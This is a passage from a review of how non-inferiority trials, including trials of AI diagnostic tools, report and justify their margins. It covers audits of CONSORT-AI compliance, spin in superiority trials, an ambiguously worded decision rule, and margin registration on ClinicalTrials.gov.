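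This comparison can't isolate the effect of the extension. The number of such trials published each year had grown 2.6-fold, and many of the additional trials may have appeared in journals with weaker peer review. Some investigators in the later group must have chosen their margins before the extension existed. Different people also did the two audits, so a change of a few points could come from differences in their judgement. When Schiller's reviewers independently rated the same reports, their agreement on whether a report included both analyses was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

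The improvement between 2014 and 2019 is larger, but both years came after the 2012 revision, so there are no earlier trials to compare them with. Sengul also reports that the share of trials that concealed, or probably concealed, which group the next patient would join rose from 46% to 97% in those five years. Practice seldom changes that fast, and the reviewers may have judged the two years differently.

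The audits show that publishing guidance was not enough. Only 16 of the 209 reports from 2009 cited the extension, three years after it appeared. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* (Cho, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 trials from 2004 to 2024 that tested non-inferiority against or with a placebo. Again, 96% had specified a margin in advance, but only 41% justified it.

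### Conclusions that the results do not support

Schiller and colleagues judged that 14 of the 209 reports they reviewed had a wrong conclusion and another 30 had one that made no sense given the results, for a total of 21%.

Cho and colleagues describe a trial that compared bisoprolol with a placebo and concluded that the drug was non-inferior. The margin was a 30% fall in the outcome, which Cho and colleagues converted to an absolute difference of −1.38. The published estimate was −0.41, with an interval from −1.67 to 2.49. Cho and colleagues suspected a typographical error because the interval is not symmetrical around the estimate, but the trial's investigators gave them no conclusive explanation. The midpoint of the interval is +0.41, so either the estimate or both limits probably have the wrong sign. In either case the lower limit is beyond the margin, so the trial did not show non-inferiority.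 Readers could easily miss this because the paper gave the margin as a percentage and the result as an absolute difference.

Other misleading claims of similarity come from trials that never had a margin. Rajendrabose, Collet and colleagues (2024), in *Some superiority trials with nonsignificant results published in high impact factor journals*, examined 147 superiority trials from 2021 that compared two active treatments and found no significant difference. They judged that 19 of these (13%) could have been non-inferiority trials, because the new treatment had some other advantage, such as lower cost or better safety. Of those 19 trials, 18 reported registration, and all 18 had planned a superiority test.

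Spin, meaning a conclusion that distorts the result, appeared in the main text of 11 of the 19 papers (58%), compared with 24 of the other 128 (19%). Typically, the authors recommended the new treatment because its efficacy was "comparable" or because it had other advantages. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, since authors can only cite an advantage if the treatment has one. But such advantages do tempt authors to spin their results, and a team whose AI saves reading time would be just as tempted if its accuracy results showed no significant difference.

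Relabelling these trials as non-inferiority trials afterwards would not have solved the problem, because they were typically too small. Their median size was 120 patients. With 60 in each group and a success rate of 80%, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 percentage points on either side, which is too wide for most sensible margins. Rajendrabose and colleagues wrote to the investigators from all 19 trials. Of the 14 who replied, three had considered a non-inferiority design and only two could suggest a margin.

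Poor reporting does not seem to be mainly a way to hide failure. Rehal and colleagues expected badly reported trials to claim non-inferiority more often, but only 62% of the 29 worst-reported trials claimed it, compared with 86% of the 64 they graded as good. Well-reported trials can still be oversold outside the paper, as MASAI was in its university's press release.

### Audits of AI trials

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) assessed 65 randomised trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial complied with 90% of the combined checklist. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) checked trials and protocols against the AI items. The trials adequately reported 65% of the applicable items, according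 to a summary in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Ko's own audit covers 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all of which tested large language models.

| CONSORT-AI item | 65 AI trials (Martindale) | 74 generative AI reports (Ko) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the software | 20% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
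| Handling of poor or missing input | 63% | 0% |
| People's role in handling the input | 97% | 34% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between the columns. Ko and colleagues split most items into several detailed questions and counted an item as reported only if the paper answered all of them. Martindale and colleagues counted items that did not apply as met. Some items also fit chatbots poorly, since a typed question, for example, has no image quality to assess. In both audits, about four in five reports left out the software version, even though a finding of non-inferiority applies only to the version tested.

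Neither audit shows how well AI trials report margins, and CONSORT-AI does not cover margins. No review of margins in AI diagnostic studies appears to have been published. The nearest substitute is *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, which covers 16 articles. Four set no margin, and another four gave no reason for theirs. Seven tested only for a difference and claimed non-inferiority when they found none, a mistake repeated in the later study with 204 radiologists.

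Individual AI studies vary in how much they report. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence* (2023), on oesophageal cancer, states its margin of ten percentage points, its 90% interval, its power and the accuracies found in an earlier study. It also states clearly that the researchers would recommend the AI to general endoscopists if the lower limit of the interval was −10 points or higher. They don't explain why a ten-point loss would be acceptable.

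### A decision rule that can be read backwards

The British validation study by Cushnan and colleagues is careful in several ways. For instance, it explains that its five-point margin is an absolute difference, such as a fall in specificity from 92% to 87%. But under its stated decision rule, the AI is non-inferior if the lower point of the 95% interval for the difference "is less than the non-inferiority range".

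The sentence does not specify the order of subtraction. The table applies two readings to invented results, one taking the difference as AI minus human with a limit of −5 and the other as human minus AI with a limit of +5.

| Interval for AI minus human, in points | Correct conclusion | Rule read as AI minus human | Rule read as human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior | Not shown | Non-inferior |
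| −8 to +2 | Inconclusive | Non-inferior | Non-inferior |
| −12 to −6 | Worse by more than the margin | Non-inferior | Not shown |

If the difference is AI minus human, the rule is backwards, because it fails the good AI and passes the bad one. If the difference is human minus AI, the rule passes any AI unless the whole interval lies at or beyond the margin, so an inconclusive study counts as a success. The researchers presumably meant that the largest loss compatible with the data should be less than five points, which is correct. Elsewhere they explain that every difference in the range must be clinically unimportant, which suggests that they understood the test and only worded the rule wrongly.

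Readers cannot settle this by comparing a published interval with the margin, as they normally could, because the paper deliberately withholds the product's name and performance and focuses on lessons for future evaluations.

Cushnan and colleagues also report a puzzling power calculation, in which 470 cancers would give 90% power with a ten-point margin and 80% with a five-point margin. If the AI and the readers are equally accurate, a study with 80% power at a five-point margin has more than 99.9% power at ten points, and a study with 90% power at a ten-point margin has only about 37% at five. The two reported figures must rest on different assumptions, which the paper does not give.

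Choi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their heart attack study by stating the direction of the difference, which confidence limit they use and the sign of the margin, in wording any author could copy. To count as non-inferior, the AI needed an "AI-minus-clinician difference" whose 95% interval had its lower end above −0.05.

### Why compliance stays partial

Few journals require the specialised checklists. Martindale's 65 trials appeared in 52 journals, of which 28 required CONSORT 2010 and only two required CONSORT-AI. Median compliance was 92% in journals that required CONSORT 2010 and 82% in the others. The two trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI complied fully. This is weak evidence that requirements work, because stricter journals may attract better-written papers. Rehal's seven journals all referred authors to CONSORT, yet fewer than half of the trials justified the margin,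 so referring authors to a guideline evidently achieves little unless an editor checks that they followed it.

*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) describes manual assessment as slow and hard to scale, and tests whether language models could check trial reports against CONSORT-AI. Martindale and colleagues suggest a simpler step, in which authors tick the type of study when they submit a paper and the journal's system sends them the right checklist.

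Lack of space explains part of the problem. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes protocols alongside its trials, so Rehal and colleagues could check them for details missing from the articles. Of the 61 articles from that journal, 31% justified the margin, and the figure rose to 64% when the protocols were included. For about a third of these trials, the investigators had justified the margin only in the protocol. Publishing protocols online costs little and would help at every journal, but 22 of the 61 trials had no justification in either place.

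Rehal and colleagues found that guidelines differ on which analysis should come first and whether to use a 90% or 95% confidence interval, so an author can follow one guideline and fall short of another.

Commercial pressure cannot fully explain missing justifications for margins, since publicly funded UK trials justified theirs about as often as the 2019 trials did, though sponsors may prefer not to draw attention to a generous margin. Commercial interests are more visible in what AI companies disclose. The company in Cushnan's study declined to provide scores or the locations of suspicious areas, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI had flagged the same cancer as the human readers.

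### Registering the margin

Public registration could show whether investigators chose the margin before they saw the results, but few registry entries include the margin. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, traced 266 treatment trials completed between 2010 and 2015. Investigators gave the margin at registration for only 8 trials (3%). They added it while enrolling patients for another 11, and for 20 more they added it after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome, too late to show that they had chosen it before seeing the results. Of the 208 trials later published as non-inferiority trials, 94% had a margin in the paper.

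Among 327 trials registered in 2022 and the first half of 2023, 30 (9%) gave the margin at registration, and 6 of those explained it. The registry entries for MASAI and EDITH both state a margin, which is better than usual.

There is little direct evidence that registration keeps margins fixed. Only five trials in the older group gave a margin both at registration and in the paper, and all five kept it the same. Reinaud and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which 9% of margins differed between the protocol sent to an ethics committee and the publication. In their own sample, 37 of 103 trials had a different main analysis population in the paper than in the results posted on the registry.

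They recommend that registries add compulsory fields for the type of design and the margin. ClinicalTrials.gov has no standard category for non-inferiority trials, so investigators have to register a margin in a field meant for something else. With a compulsory field, they would have to state the margin before recruiting patients, and anyone could see later changes in the registry's dated history, although the field would not ensure that the margin was sensible.
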